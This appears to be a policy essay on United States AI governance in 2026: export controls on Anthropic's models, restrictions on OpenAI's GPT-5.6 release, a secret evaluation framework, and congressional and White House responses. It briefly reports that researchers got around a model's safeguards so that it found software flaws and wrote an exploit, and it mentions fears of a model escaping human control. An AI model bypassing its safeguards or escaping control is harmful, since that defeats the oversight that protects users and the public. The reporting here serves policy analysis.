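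The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, and let it help choose those partners. The order says that nothing in the section setting up this process authorizes mandatory licensing. Its test would cover a model that escapes human control, the danger Coxon and Hubinger fear most, only if that model were also good at hacking.

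### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department put both under export controls. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

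The two sides agree that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much the flaw mattered. Sacks wrote on X that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

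Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the trick had only got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. It also says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same exploit when the company tested them. If so, the controls did not keep any of the capabilities in Amazon's report out of China's reach. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but several of the models are public, so other researchers could repeat the test.

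Albergotti reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would be a much better reason for export controls. But Anthropic said officials never raised it in their talks about the controls, which is odd if it was one of their main concerns.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

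Sacks defended the controls in public, but other people seem to have made the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was Amazon's point of contact. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Sacks that week as stepping back from day-to-day work, with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carrying on his agenda inside the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

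Sacks's defense is hard to reconcile with his position in May, when he warned that a voluntary review would slow innovation. Three weeks later, he supported a compulsory order that took a product away from all its users. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer model ahead of safety. He could answer that the government was responding to one reported flaw rather than examining every model in advance.

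That answer doesn't cover the request two White House offices made to OpenAI in late June, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. One of the offices was the science office, run by Kratsios, who co-chairs the president's council with Sacks.

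About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, and the full launch came on 9 July. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company normally needs permission before it acts, under a published standard, and can appeal a refusal. The June measures had only some of these features.

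| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework in the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Export controls | None, a request | None, voluntary |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release | Before trusted partners get access |
| Did wider access wait for the government? | Yes | Yes | Only if the company takes part |
| Published standard | None | None | None |

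*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for calling this licensing. It argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what could happen to a company that resisted. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request it disliked, and on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. After that, a company with a comparable model would be unwise to treat the review as optional.

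The claim that OpenAI acted out of fear is the weakest part of the argument. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. The source also denied that the government was intervening more in general, and said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. But if every model with those abilities gets the same treatment, the most capable models need government approval in practice, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

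Just Security, a legal affairs site, makes the best argument on the other side, which is that the order creates no mandatory system and the president couldn't lawfully create one without a statute, so courts would quickly block an attempt. This is persuasive about the order, but the government used a different power against Anthropic. That power comes from export control law, a statute that exempts most decisions made under it from the court review that other agencies face. A company could still bring a constitutional challenge, but it would lose sales during the case.

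People who want very different policies dislike the result. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, which is Sacks's usual argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government should have a proper legal power over dangerous models, but called these restrictions "the worst version" of licensing because they were arbitrary and came after the release.

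The measures delayed the companies less than the arguments about them might suggest. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and OpenAI's launch took 13 days longer, but neither had to stop training its next model. The June interventions therefore don't contradict Trump's refusal to slow development itself, which Amodei and Coxon wanted to limit.

### The secret framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to decide how the voluntary reviews would work. They announced on 3 August that they had finished. A day later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had no plans to publish the result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the rules for such an important technology shouldn't be secret and voluntary. Five Democratic senators complained of an "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026).

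There is good reason to keep the document's hacking test secret, since publishing it would help a developer train a model to pass it and might give hackers ideas. But that doesn't explain hiding which companies the rules cover or how a company could challenge a decision. Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's analysis, wrote that outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

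Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in July and sent edits. The White House said it was consulting many more companies, and some smaller ones attended the August meeting. Even so, the process fits Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture better than California's safety law does, because large developers helped write rules that a small competitor can't look up.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it refused to release any of the 30 most important records, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.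 Bot Mutiny lists the legal grounds for withholding this document, one of which applies only to information classified for national security. The refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Congress in September

Some members of Congress were worried before Coxon resigned. On 10 August a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) cited the summer's hacking incidents and urged Speaker Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also joined Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence.

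Johnson controlled what the House voted on, and he didn't want to hurry. On 13 September he said the country should "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). That week 107 House Democrats, about half of the total, asked him to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called AI safety a serious issue (Stan, 2026, *“Action, not vacation”: House Democrats push AI votes*).

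The Democrats' request was partly campaigning, since they knew Johnson was unlikely to keep Republicans in Washington weeks before an election. But Johnson's caution also had drawbacks. In March he had promised to act on the White House's plan for a national AI law, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Congress was still stalled in September. Without a law, decisions about releasing models stayed with the officials who had made them in June.

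### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor check whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board read the auditors' reports. The Associated Press noted that some of the companies already did some of this or had promised to.

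The design resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. US public companies must have internal controls over their finances, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. But under that law, an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a separate body inspects the auditors. Accountants also have detailed standards for judging controls, while AI auditors have few.

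Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and, in a remark quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it isn't legally binding. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim that it deceived customers or investors. That would punish the broken promise, but the Accord sets no standard for how good the controls have to be.

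*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." Two weeks earlier, Sacks had accused the industry of wanting to form a cartel. The Accord avoids the worst of the cartel risk because each company hires its own auditor and doesn't have to agree with competitors on how fast to build.

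It otherwise suits Sacks, since it creates no law and leaves safety to the companies. That is weak evidence that he shaped it, because Trump wanted the same things. However, one sentence says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", which goes against Sacks's view that the country needs no new regulation.

On the day of the signing, Trump also said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Altman, meanwhile, told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The company had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. Sacks had told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were worried, which was roughly what OpenAI was doing.

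During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House had also made a small agreement with China to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such a channel is much easier to agree on than a joint slowdown, because neither side has to inspect the other's data centers. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese networks by accident, officials could explain what had happened before China took it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and both kept building missiles for decades.

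Trump made clear he wanted little more than that. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?" Given the numbers in the race game, doing nothing makes sense if AI is safe, but his government had by then agreed to prepare for accidents.

### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. AI probably wasn't the main reason. According to Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It is hard to tell how much their spending affected the results, since the industry's biggest network had backed many Republicans in a bad year for the party.

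The result ends Johnson's control of the House agenda, but Trump can veto any law that Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a bill would need many Republicans. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, on a defense bill. Republicans will sometimes oppose the White House on AI, as they did in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote for state AI laws in 2025, but a ban on superintelligence would be a much harder vote for them.

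Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that Trump needs. Without his signature, committees can call Altman, Amodei or Lutnick to testify, and they can subpoena the seven-page framework. The government has used the Freedom of Information Act to keep the framework from the public, but the Act explicitly does not authorize withholding information from Congress. Trump could still claim executive privilege and fight in court. In his first term, a House committee waited about two years to question his former White House counsel, Don McGahn.

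Sacks will have less official power to shape the outcome than he had a year earlier. Clayton is AI czar, and the council Sacks co-chairs expires in January unless Trump renews it. But Sacks had no White House staff job in May either, and he could still reach the president by phone on the morning of a signing.
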